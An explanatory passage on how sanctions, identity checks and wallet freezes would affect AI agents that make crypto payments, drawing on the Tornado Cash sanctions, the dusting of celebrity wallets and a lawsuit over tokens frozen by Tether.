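Tornado Cash had many users who were not laundering money. OFAC said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, but that figure appears to be the total that passed through it. Elliptic could link about $1.5 billion to crime. One of the users who sued had wanted to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

The sanctions also affected people who had never used the program. Soon after the listing, someone sent small amounts of ether through it to the public wallets of celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. The recipients couldn't refuse the payments, so on a strict reading they had all dealt with a sanctioned entity. OFAC said it would not prioritize such cases. A hosting provider whose wallet accepts tokens from anyone could face the same problem with payments from a banned agent.

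Identity checks would burden small purchases most. If a customer makes 50 payments of 3 cents, the seller receives $1.50, which wouldn't cover even a $2 identity check. Sellers would probably rely on a shared list such as the card networks', which spreads the cost of one check over many shops. But a student without a bank card, or a programmer in a country the networks avoid, might then be unable to run an agent. A mistake on the list would also affect an honest agent at every shop that used the list.

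Freezes can also be wrong, and a wallet's owner may learn of one only when a payment fails. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether over $44.7 million in frozen tokens. It claimed that Tether froze them at the request of Bulgarian police who had not followed proper legal procedure. Someone whose agent has $200 in its wallet probably can't afford such a lawsuit.
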